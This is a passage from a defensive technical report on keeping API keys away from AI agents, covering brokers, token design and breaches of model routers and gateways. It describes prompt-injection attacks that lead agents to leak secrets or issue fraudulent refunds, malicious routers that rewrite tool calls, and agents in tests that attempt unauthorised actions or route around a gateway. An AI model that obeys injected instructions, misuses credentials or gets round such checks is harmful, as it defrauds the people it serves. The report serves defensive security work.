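This calculation assumes that the thief gets one copy, for example from a stolen log. A thief who stays inside the monitor for 12 hours could copy all 72 tokens issued in that time and again issue 4,320 refunds, now worth up to $216,000. The short lifetime doesn't reduce the loss during those 12 hours, but the thief loses access within ten minutes of leaving the monitor. A copied permanent key would work until the shop cancelled it.

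| | Permanent key | Ten-minute token, refunds under $50 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, noticed after 12 hours | $345,600 | Less than $3,000 |
| Thief inside the monitor for 12 hours | $345,600 | Less than $216,000 |
| Access after the thief leaves the monitor | Until the shop cancels the key | Up to ten minutes |

Limiting the number of refunds per hour would help more against a persistent thief. The shop normally issues about 42 refunds an hour. A limit of 60 would keep the loss over 12 hours under $36,000, even if the thief took every refund.

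The $50 limit also needs to apply to the total refunded on each order. Otherwise, a thief could refund a $147 order in three payments of $49. Refunds of $50 or more would need another route, such as staff approval.

A short-lived token must also be renewed. If the agent program renews it through the monitor, the monitor sees the refresh token, which may last much longer. On Stripe's MCP server, for instance, an OAuth session can last 14 days. The Model Context Protocol requires authorisation servers to replace the refresh token at each use when the client has no secret of its own. The server can then detect a theft if the thief and the agent program both try to use the same refresh token. Sending renewals by a route that bypasses the monitor is safer still.

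### Support in 2026

Most tools that agents reach through MCP still rely on bearer credentials. The current specification requires clients that use its authorisation system to send a bearer token in a header with every request. According to the project's roadmap, updated in November, existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

DPoP is not yet part of the Model Context Protocol. In March, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* (2026) listed a DPoP proposal as under review but outside the main priorities. By August, Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (2026) listed finalising it as a priority, along with standard token exchange. The maintainers have moved the target for the next version of the specification from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and the roadmap gives no guarantee that DPoP will be ready by then. The project's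 two official authorisation extensions, one for programs that run without a user and one for companies that manage access centrally, don't add DPoP either.

DPoP is also poorly suited to MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent and don't use HTTP, because its proofs include an HTTP method and address. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes packing the token and the proof into a single object that works over MCP and other protocols. The proposal is an internet draft, and the May version was due to expire on 20 November.

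Outside MCP, support is uneven. According to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), the social network Bluesky requires DPoP, and FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules for financial services, accepts it. Web servers already widely supported mutual TLS when the IETF published RFC 8705, but each service still has to check that the certificate matches the token. Token exchange was already in use when RFC 8693 made it a standard, and a co-author's post on self-issued.info listed Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce as existing users. Those companies may not offer it for every tool an agent might call, so a customer has to check each service's documentation.

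### When a service accepts only an API key

The shop controls both the agent program and its own broker, so it can use better credentials between them even if the payment service accepts only a plain API key. The agent program signs each refund request, including a digest of its body. The monitor reads the request and approves it. The broker then checks the signature, attaches the API key and sends an ordinary request to the service.

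A thief who controls the monitor can still read and block refunds, but can no longer create or change them. The shop can also give the agent program tokens that expire after ten minutes and that only the broker accepts. The broker can enforce the $50 limit, which can't be set through Stripe's key permissions.

The broker can't check whether the agent had a good reason for a refund. If a prompt injection leads the agent to propose an unjustified refund, the agent program will sign it, and the monitor has to catch it. If an attacker controls the monitor as well, only the broker's limits and Stripe's own rules remain as safeguards.

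A shop that doesn't want to run a broker has weaker options. It can let Stripe traffic through the monitor unread and use a verdict service to check the amounts. If the monitor has to decrypt the traffic, the shop can restrict the key's permissions and replace the key regularly. Replacing the key helps only once an attacker is out of the monitor, because otherwise the next refund request exposes the new key.

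Some services also let customers limit a key to certain network addresses. A thief who copies the key then can't use it unless they can send requests from an approved address. When a monitor in the vendor's cloud connects to the service, the vendor's address has to be on the list, so a thief inside the monitor can use the key from there.

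## Proxies that hold the credentials themselves

A credential broker can also do the monitoring. It holds the real key and receives every request that needs it, so it can check each request before attaching the key. According to Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain arrived at this design independently. Infisical makes its own open-source broker, Agent Vault. Unlike Pipelock, all of these products take the key away from the agent, but the broker still has to hold it.

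### A refund from a Docker sandbox

Docker makes software that runs programs in isolated environments. Its Sandboxes product runs an AI agent in one of these on the user's own computer, called the host, and runs a proxy outside the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists built-in rules for 11 services, most of which host language models. Stripe isn't on the list, so the shop would describe it in a kit, which is a package of settings for an agent. The $10 refund would then work like this:

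1. The shop stores its Stripe key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. The kit specifies which web address may receive the key and which header it belongs in.
2. The first time someone runs the kit, they approve the credential and the address.
3. The sandbox starts with a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", in the environment variable where the agent program expects a key.
4. The agent program builds the refund request with the placeholder and sends it over HTTPS.
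5. The proxy intercepts the request and compares its destination with the rules. Because the request is going to Stripe, the proxy looks up the real key and overwrites the header.
6. The proxy forwards the request to Stripe and passes the reply back to the sandbox.

If a prompt injection makes the agent send the same request to an attacker's server, the proxy finds no matching rule and doesn't add the key. If the network rules allow the connection, the attacker may learn some order details but gets only a placeholder instead of the key. The proxy doesn't add keys to unencrypted HTTP requests either.

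Docker has a second, experimental method for programs that check the format of a key when they start. The proxy replaces the placeholder only in chosen request headers. It also masks any copies of the secret it finds in the reply, including Base64 copies. Docker acknowledges that this filter can miss a secret, for example if a service splits it across several fields. The filter doesn't cover keys that the user stores in the ordinary way.

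A kit can also opt out of the OAuth protection, which lets the real token enter the sandbox. The shop should read a kit's settings before approving it.

### Session tokens and vaults at Anthropic

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. At first, a single container held the agent program, the credentials and any code the model wrote. As Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains, an attacker then only needed a prompt injection that got the model to read its own environment. With the credentials found there, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

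Anthropic could have narrowed the tokens' permissions, but this would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token. It moved the tokens out of the model's reach instead. If the shop used this service with Stripe's MCP server, a refund would take these steps:

1. The shop stores an OAuth token for Stripe's server in a vault, which links the token to that server's address.
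2. The shop starts a session and names the vault that the session may use.
3. The model calls the refund tool. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find the Stripe token in the vault, and calls Stripe's server with it.
5. The result returns to the model. Neither the model nor the program that runs it receives the Stripe token.

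For Git, the standard tool for managing code, Anthropic instead uses a repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and connects the token to that copy, so the agent can fetch and submit changes without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain how it keeps this token away from other code in the same sandbox.

Anthropic later added placeholders for command-line tools, according to its *New in Claude Managed Agents*. They work much as they do in Docker. By default, the proxy replaces the placeholder in both the headers and the body of a request, according to *Authenticate with vaults*. A manipulated agent could then put the placeholder in a refund note and get the real key back in Stripe's reply, because the proxy doesn't remove secrets from replies. It is worth changing the default to headers only, which prevents this.

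Placeholders also don't work for programs that use the secret to sign requests, as Amazon's cloud service requires. The program would sign with the placeholder and the service would reject the signature, so the broker would have to sign the requests itself.

### The case for a broker

An agent can't leak a key it doesn't have, however cleverly an attacker words the prompt injection. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, which used the title of a proposed code change to take over several coding agents and make them leak secrets through the code-hosting site. Blocking unknown sites wouldn't have helped, because the agents needed that site for their work. To stop the leak, a firewall such as Pipelock would have had to detect each secret in the outgoing text. If a broker had held the real credentials, the agents would have had only placeholders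 to leak.

A broker also makes the check hard to avoid. In the tests of *aiAuthZ*, some models got around the gateway by using other tools. An agent that got around a broker would reach Stripe with only a placeholder, and Stripe would refuse the request. As long as the agent can't find another copy of the key, the shop therefore gets complete mediation for calls that need the key, even if its network rules have a gap.

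The shop can also replace or withdraw a key in one place, without searching every machine for copies. How quickly this takes effect depends on the product:

- In Docker's local sandboxes, a change to a stored key takes effect without a restart. If Docker fetches the key from a password manager, however, it reuses the value for 55 minutes by default.
- At Anthropic, running sessions pick up a changed or deleted credential without a restart.
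- At OpenAI, which offers similar vaults, an existing sandbox keeps the old credential until the customer starts a new session. Deleting a credential doesn't stop a running session or cancel the original token.

In an emergency, the shop should cancel the key at Stripe first, since that works whatever the broker has kept.

Finally, a broker works with existing services because a placeholder, unlike DPoP or signed requests, requires no changes at the service. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% depended on fixed keys or tokens.

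Together, these are strong reasons to take the key away from the agent, whether the shop or an outside company runs the broker.

### Many keys in one place

A credential broker concentrates risk. Hartman, who proposed one, calls it "the highest-value target in the architecture" (quoted in Posta, 2026). In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, a post on the blog of the agent proxy agentgateway, Posta asks how many stored credentials an attacker can read after taking over the program that stores them.

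Encrypting the store is only a partial answer, because the program has to decrypt credentials to use them. In the designs Posta compares, the program encrypts each credential with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key. The damage depends on who controls the master key:

| Control of the master key | What an attacker inside the program can read |
|---|---|
| The program can read the master key | Every credential, including ones stored later. The attacker can copy the master key and work offline. |
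| A separate key service holds it and decrypts on request | Every credential, but only while the attacker has access. The key service logs each request, and the company can cut off access. |
| The key service also requires a separate permit for each credential | Only credentials for which the attacker can get a permit |

The last design adds an approval service that can issue permits but has no stored credentials and can't decrypt anything. Before it issues a permit, it checks the user's login and a signed proof that the user's request is recent. The proof comes from the gateway that received the request, lasts about 30 seconds and works once. The permit covers only that user's credential. An attacker who controls both programs can get permits for every user, which removes this design's advantage over the second.

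The approval service greatly reduces what an attacker can steal in a brief intrusion. But the program still decrypts a credential for each genuine request, so an attacker who keeps access can collect the ones in regular use. The extra design work would bring little benefit to a shop with one Stripe key and a thousand refunds a day. It is more useful to a company whose broker holds tokens for hundreds of employees, because most of those tokens are unused at any given moment.

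The login to a broker can itself be worth stealing. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a customer's workspace could start a session with any vault in that workspace. A thief with such a key couldn't read a Stripe token stored in a vault, but could start an agent that used it.

### Using a key without reading it

A misled agent can misuse a key without reading it. If the agent asks for a bad refund, the broker will attach the real key. This is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*. The essay describes a compiler, a program that translates source code. The operating system let the compiler write to a protected directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and gave the name of the billing file. The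 compiler had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the billing information.

The user couldn't have written to the file directly. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy proposed replacing the file name with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user could then have passed the compiler only permissions they already had.

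A broker separates the choice of what to act on from the authority to act. For example, the agent names a charge, and the broker supplies the authority to refund it. The request looks the same whether the agent chose that charge because a customer complained or because an attacker told it to.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a person or program and a resource it may use. A confused-deputy attack occurs when the agent uses a resource and

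(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee without access to the salary database asks for a list of everyone's salary from an agent that has access. The agent should apply the employee's permissions, not its own.

Like the identity checks in *aiAuthZ*, this definition misses a prompt injection in a ticket that a support manager asks the agent to process. The manager is allowed to issue refunds, so the formula does not flag a refund triggered by the injection.

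Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's one token covered every repository the user could reach, so a broker that attached the same token would have allowed the same attack.

The problem also applies to keys that never leave secure storage. Docker can connect a sandbox to the user's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys for remote computers. Code in the sandbox can't copy these keys, but it can request signatures with them, so it can log in wherever the user can if the network rules allow it. Docker connects sandboxes to the SSH agent by default, although its newest type of kit has to request this.

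### Checks on each call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use. By default, none checks whether a particular call is acceptable, such as whether the agent may send a payout to the account it names. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's ordinary code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server or the approval rules Stripe applies to agents' keys.

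Models often attempt such calls. In a related benchmark of 27 models, the cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the leading models in 18.9%. Mellafe Zuvic designed these attacks to look like a necessary part of the user's task, so the rates don't apply to attacks in general.

A broker can reduce the damage with several kinds of rules. The simplest is destination binding, which limits each key to certain web addresses. It stops the agent from sending the Stripe key to an attacker, but it doesn't stop a bad refund, because that request goes to Stripe.

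Rules can also cover the path within a site. In an example from Loganathan (2026), *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, LangChain's proxy attaches a GitHub token only to requests about repositories or the user's profile. The shop could limit its key to Stripe's refund address, which would block payouts even if the key allowed them.

The research prototype *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) adds a request schema, which describes the fields a request may contain. The agent first requests permission for a type of action, such as sending a refund request to one address on Stripe's site. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session. The agent then submits the refund request with the handle. The broker checks the handle's expiry time and remaining uses, compares the request with the permitted address and schema, and only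 then attaches the key.

A schema can reject a refund with a missing amount, but it can't determine whether the customer deserves the money. To check values as well as format, Mellafe Zuvic built a program called ScopeGate, which applies these tests in order:

1. The policy mentions the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the destination account, have permitted values.
3. The amount is an ordinary number between zero and a fixed limit.
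4. The call has a unique reference where the policy requires one, so that a program can't accidentally repeat it.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a test or causes an error. An early version of its check on amounts rejected those above the limit, but it let through the special software value "not a number", because testing whether that value is above a limit always gives "false".

The policy must come from people or systems that the model can't influence. If the model could add an account to the permitted list, a prompt injection could make it add the attacker's account. In CapSeal, agents request their own permissions, so the broker is only as strict as the policy that approves those requests.

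The shop could come closer to Hardy's solution by having its own software create a handle when a customer opens a ticket. The handle would permit one refund on the order in that ticket, up to the price paid. If an attacker wrote in the ticket that a supervisor had approved refunds on twenty orders, the agent would have a handle for only one. The attacker could still get one undeserved refund, which a person or a monitor that reads the ticket might catch.

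### Profiles and a risky default

A company with several agents needs different rules for each. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira, a security company, that uses profiles for this. The agent sends a gateway key and the name of a profile with each request. The gateway checks the key, then whether the profile allows the requested tool. If both checks pass, it attaches the real credential. The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent, but it still checks each call because a prompt injection might mention a tool that the agent was never shown.

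However, unless an administrator ties a gateway key to a profile, whoever uses the key can choose any profile. Suppose the shop has one agent that issues refunds and another that only answers questions about opening hours. If the second agent's gateway key has no fixed profile, someone who steals it can select the refund profile and use the Stripe key, even though the Stripe key stays encrypted.

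Tying each key to one profile fixes this. The shop can test it by sending a request that combines the opening-hours key with the refund profile. The gateway should refuse it. Help Net Security also found that Tuskira's demonstration set-up stores up to 1 MiB of each message to and from the language model, which may include customers' data. An administrator can turn this storage off.

### What the tests covered

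Three studies from 2026 are often relevant to claims about brokers, but they provide much better evidence about leaked keys than about misused ones.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. On 27 September, they ran fixed checks from inside the product's sandbox. In one experiment, code without a key called GitHub and got an authenticated reply, which showed that the proxy had attached the credential. Across this and a second experiment, they searched environment variables and common file locations for secrets, sent requests to sites that echo whatever they receive, and called an unrelated service. All 16 checks, in seven categories, gave the expected result.

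The second experiment used FRED, a source of economic data. The vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so the call failed. The researchers count this as a configuration error, not a security failure. The failed call also makes the experiment less informative, because no successful call confirmed that the proxy was attaching a usable key that could have leaked.

The checks didn't include a model under attack, a redirect to another site or a compromised destination. The researchers also didn't verify how the vault encrypts keys or separates customers. They rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. They judged that the vault lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

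*Caging the Agents* provides even less evidence about brokering. It reports on nine agents at a healthcare company. Its security design includes a separate container for credentials, but the paper lists that container as part of a future system. An AI agent audited the older virtual machines and fixed the four most serious problems by deleting exposed keys and tightening file permissions. The most recent machine image still kept credentials in files. The paper describes 90 days of improvements, although the three images it lists are only 34 days apart.

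It also compares its defences with 11 failures that other researchers had observed in agents, and concludes that the defences directly address nine. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than tests, and the paper doesn't credit the credential container with stopping any of the 11.

The CapSeal researchers tested a working prototype against two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. They used scripted tasks of three types, each with an HTTP service and with SSH:

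| Test | HTTP, direct access | HTTP, CapSeal | SSH, direct access | SSH, CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals the key | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent uses the key outside its permitted scope | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent completes a legitimate task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The HTTP result for revealed keys is clear. But no system allowed any unauthorised use, including the systems without CapSeal's restrictions, so the tests can't show whether those restrictions work. The reported margin of error implies about 100 trials for each result on unauthorised use. More trials of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the researchers needed attacks that succeeded without the broker.

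The CapSeal paper reports results for most of its planned evaluation, including a speed test in which CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to an HTTP request. It reports no results for a planned extra experiment on poisoned MCP tools, whose descriptions contain hidden instructions. It also reports no attack tests of the protections against repeated requests or altered logs.

In tests of misuse, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed set and all 29 from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the tests, and a list of permitted accounts will always block an account that isn't on it. The results show that the program applies its rules correctly, but a shop would still have to write rules that separate good refunds from bad ones. ScopeGate's rules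 also don't limit the total across many small refunds.

### Who runs the broker

Whether brokering gives an outside company custody of the shop's key depends on who runs the broker and where the broker gets its credentials.

| Broker | Who runs it | Tool credentials an outside company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes, on a local computer | The customer | None, if the key is in the host's keychain |
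| Infisical's Agent Vault | The customer | None, if the customer also runs the store that supplies the keys |
| Tuskira's gateway | The customer | None |
| Anthropic's vaults | Anthropic | API keys, access tokens and refresh tokens |
| OpenAI's vaults | OpenAI | API keys, access tokens and refresh tokens |
| LangSmith's proxy, with stored secrets | LangChain | API keys |
| LangSmith's proxy, with credentials on request | LangChain, with a service run by the customer | Whatever the customer's service returns, for a limited time |

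An organization that runs its own broker has to protect it. Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine from the agent because containers on the same machine share a kernel, and a kernel flaw could let the agent reach the keys. It also recommends making the broker reachable only from the agent's private network, since outsiders might otherwise be able to send requests through it.

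Another Agent Vault setting replaces every placeholder in a request with the real key, wherever the placeholder appears. This helps with services that use unusual formats, but it could leak the key if a placeholder appears in, for example, a refund note.

The best argument for paying an outside company to run the broker is that some organizations would protect their own badly. A company with a security team may protect a key better than an organization that keeps it in a configuration file. But the company's vault also holds other customers' keys, which makes it a more attractive target, and the organization can't easily inspect the vault.

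The choice also depends on what the outside company already does. Anthropic runs the agent, the sandbox and the connection to the tools, so it could already misuse the shop's access during a session. Storing the key with Anthropic also lets it act outside a session, but doesn't involve another company. Giving the key to a separate monitoring company does involve another one, which may need only the description of each refund.

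When LangSmith's proxy needs a credential for a request, it can get one from a service that the customer runs, and it blocks the request if that service fails. The customer can keep the long-lived refresh token and return a short-lived access token. The proxy keeps a copy of the access token for a time that the customer sets, so LangChain still has custody, but only of the short-lived token.

A customer that uses Anthropic's service but hosts its own sandboxes can run its own proxy to replace the placeholders with the real keys, so those keys don't have to enter Anthropic's vaults. OpenAI's placeholders work only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts.

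The shop can also run the broker itself and buy only the policy checks from a monitoring company. CapSeal's broker can send policy questions to an outside program and refuse the request if no answer arrives. If the monitoring company ran that program and received only a description of each refund, it would be a zero-custody monitor.

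## What breached and malicious intermediaries have cost

In theory, breaking into a credential broker gives an attacker working keys, while breaking into a zero-custody monitor gives them only the data it receives. Several incidents since 2025 show what attackers took in practice, but almost none involved a monitor for AI agents. Most involved other intermediaries, such as model gateways and analytics companies.

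### How researchers tested 428 model routers

A model router passes an agent's requests to a language model and returns the model's answers. Customers use routers to reach many models through one account, to pay less, or to get around regional limits on direct access. In the refund example, a router would sit between the agent program and the model, not between the agent program and Stripe. The agent program's TLS connection ends at the router, so the router can read and change everything sent in either direction.

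Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers, which they bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public online communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the procedure for each router:

1. The researchers opened an account with the router.
2. They connected a coding agent to it, inside a sandbox, and gave the agent tasks that involved running commands, installing software and editing files.
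3. They ran every tool call that came back and recorded any unexpected network connections, file changes or processes.
4. A separate AI agent reviewed the suspicious cases and sorted them into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

They also let the routers see planted credentials, such as working keys to AWS accounts that the researchers controlled and watched.

| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
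|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's software | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with a planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

The loss from the cryptocurrency key was less than $50. The AWS count is probably too low, because it includes a router only if somebody later used the key, so it omits any router whose operator copied the key and saved it.

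There were two basic types of attack. In one, the router changes the model's answer before the agent program receives it. In the other, it copies any secrets it sees but changes nothing, so the customer can't detect the attack from the traffic. Two of the free routers also hid their changes. One made none during the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only certain programming projects, in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A customer who tested either router briefly could easily have concluded that it was safe.

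These figures don't apply to the gateways that large companies buy, because the researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services. They also didn't test well-known names such as OpenRouter. Most of the routers they tested came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The paid sample is also small. One router in 28 is 3.6%, but even if the 28 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. None of the paid routers tested used the planted AWS keys, but others might. If one paid router in ten used such keys, a sample of 28 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

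### Changing a tool call without a key

Suppose the shop's agent uses a malicious router. The router never receives the Stripe key, because the agent program attaches it only after the model has answered. The router therefore has zero custody of the key and no transit access to it. But the model's answer contains the charge identifier and the amount, and the router can replace both. The agent program would then attach the real key and refund the wrong customer.

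The fraud here depends on the router's ability to alter results, which zero custody does not prevent. But zero custody does keep the router's operator from using the Stripe key directly, so the fraud ends when the shop changes routers.

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and tested it on four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. None of the programs checked that the tool call it received was the one the model had produced. Altered calls arrived in a valid format at least 99.6% of the time. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still stop the command, so the share of attacks that succeed could be lower.

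The researchers also tested defences that a customer can install. The best was a rule that blocked any command that downloaded from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package. On artificial test data, it stopped every altered command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But an attacker who knew about the rule got past it every time. A second defence, which scored each tool call for suspicious features, caught 89% of the simplest attacks and about half of the disguised ones.

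A verdict service would have a similar weakness. It could refuse an altered refund that exceeded a limit, but it would receive the altered call and couldn't compare it with the original. Liu and colleagues suggest that model providers sign their answers, so that an agent program can reject any altered on the way. Crosley reports that they found no major provider doing this. Signatures also wouldn't protect secrets in the agent's requests, because the router would still read those requests. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a hardware enclave instead.

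### Relays with honest operators and poor security

An honest intermediary can cause the same losses if its security is poor. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays at 20 web domains and 20 network addresses. Strangers made more than 40,000 attempts to use them, and the relays later became part of routes that served real customers. The researchers could see traffic from 440 Codex sessions, which contained 99 different credentials. In 401 of them, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay operator could have run commands on the users' machines.

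The users had probably never heard of these relays, because a customer chooses only the first router. That router may buy access from a second, which may buy from a third, and each can read everything that passes through it.

A larger experiment found leaks at companies that run models as well as at resellers. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a team that sent nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets between July and November 2026. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went into only one request to one provider, so any later use pointed to one route. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports evidence that attackers had compromised at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for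 tens of thousands of requests.

The prompts also went to companies that customers hadn't chosen, including some that ignored instructions not to keep data. In Moore's words, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The same limit applies when the vendor of a monitor with transit access promises to delete what the monitor reads. The promise covers only the vendor, so the shop also needs to know whether the vendor sends the text to another company, for example to have a language model score it.

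None of these providers needed an AWS key to run a model, but they received keys because the prompts contained them. Zero custody alone would not have prevented this, but removing secrets before the text left the customer's systems would have stopped at least the keys with a recognisable format from leaking.

### Stored keys at OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Anomaly, the company behind it, also offers Console, a web service that lets a team share access to AI models. Console acts as a third-party credential broker, storing the team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and attaching them to requests so that individual members never see the keys.

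On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that attackers had broken in the night before. In an email quoted by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it told customers that someone had gained access to a "legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning", and that keys saved in their workspaces might have been exposed. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider. By 20 October, it had not disclosed how the attackers got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

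Some users reported unauthorised charges of several hundred dollars, and a few reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised. OpenAI returned the credits the attackers had used. OpenCode said the attackers were using the keys for distillation (training a model on another model's answers), but outside experts questioned this.

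The harm came from storing users' credentials. Dax Raad, a co-founder, said the breach involved only Console, not the program that runs on users' computers. People who used only that program had never given the company a key, so the attackers could not take one from Console. This is the clearest natural comparison available between storing keys with a company and keeping them on users' computers, because one company offered both arrangements at the time of the break-in. The comparison is imperfect because keys on a user's own computer face other risks, including theft by malicious software.

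Zero custody would have protected the keys, but Console needed them to do its job. A team that wanted to share a key without showing it to everyone would have had to run its own broker. Spending limits at the model providers would have reduced the losses under either arrangement.

The attackers got in through a system that OpenCode was about to switch off. A customer who gives a vendor a key has to trust every system that still has a copy, including ones the current product may no longer use.

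The 1.4% is the share of one service's users affected by one breach, not the chance that a company storing keys will be breached. OpenCode and the other incidents here aren't enough to estimate that chance. An estimate would require a count of all the companies that store such keys, including those that were never breached and those that never noticed or reported a breach.

### Backdoored releases of LiteLLM

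LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company's programs reach more than 100 model providers through one interface. It stores the company's keys for those providers, so it is a broker for model access. Most of its known incidents involve copies that companies run themselves.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the hidden code searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. According to NHS Digital (2026), the code ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

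Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital says about three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the software up to 16:00 that day to check, and that longer window is the safest to use.

The hidden code could steal credentials that LiteLLM had never been given. If a company had installed LiteLLM on a developer's laptop and given it only a language-model key, the code would still have collected the developer's cloud credentials. A malicious update to a zero-custody monitor could do the same if the vendor's software runs on the shop's machine under an account that can read the Stripe key. Separate user accounts and restricted network access, as in the Pipelock set-ups, would limit this risk. A verdict service that runs on the vendor's servers avoids it, unless the shop has to install the vendor's code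 to use the service.

The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official Docker image, which pins the versions of its components. At OpenCode, by contrast, the hosted service lost keys. Running software locally is therefore not always safer than using a vendor's service. It protects a company from a break-in at the vendor's servers but exposes it to any malicious code in the vendor's next release.

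### A security scanner that could read the release keys

The cause of the LiteLLM attack is more relevant to third-party monitors than the attack itself. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace it to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically while building each release. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and because LiteLLM hadn't fixed which version to use, its build system ran a compromised copy.

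LiteLLM ran all its build steps in one shared environment that held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. The scanner didn't need these credentials but could read them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, believe the attackers obtained them this way and used them to publish the backdoored versions. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the compromise to attackers tricking a system into installing a malicious package with a familiar name. LiteLLM's account is more detailed, and the company could examine its own build system, but it published the account before finishing its investigation.

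In this case, a security tool with unnecessary access to credentials enabled thefts from many other organisations. Running the compromised scanner in an environment that held no publishing keys would have blocked this route. The scanner could still have copied the source code or reported dangerous code as safe. LiteLLM has since begun to separate its build steps and replace long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

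### Flaws that exposed a gateway's keys

Obsidian Security found three flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that together let someone with a basic account become an administrator and run code on the server (The Hacker News, 2026). That person could then read every provider key and every prompt and answer that passed through. Obsidian rated the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

In October, Check Point publicised two more flaws. One also allowed a user with the lowest level of access to take over the gateway. The other sent the gateway's requests, including its provider keys, to an attacker's server, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*. LiteLLM had already fixed both in version 1.83.9, released in April, and a Cybersecurity Help bulletin had described the first on 7 April. Companies that hadn't updated were still at risk, and some of them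 may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other AI products include it.

Crosley describes a similar flaw that affected every final release published before 9 August. Anyone with a valid login could make the gateway send its own provider keys to an address of their choice.

These redirection flaws undermine one of the main benefits of a broker, which is that a stolen gateway token should do less harm than a stolen key. The thief could exchange the token for the key, then keep using the key after losing the token. Destination binding prevents this if the gateway checks the final address of each request against a fixed list before attaching the key. LiteLLM instead tried to block dangerous settings one by one, and missed some.

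A gateway without provider keys could have had the same flaws, and an attacker could still have read or redirected the prompts, but could not have stolen keys from it. The reports describe what an attacker could have done and are not evidence that anyone used these flaws against a real company.

### AI agents that hunt for stored keys

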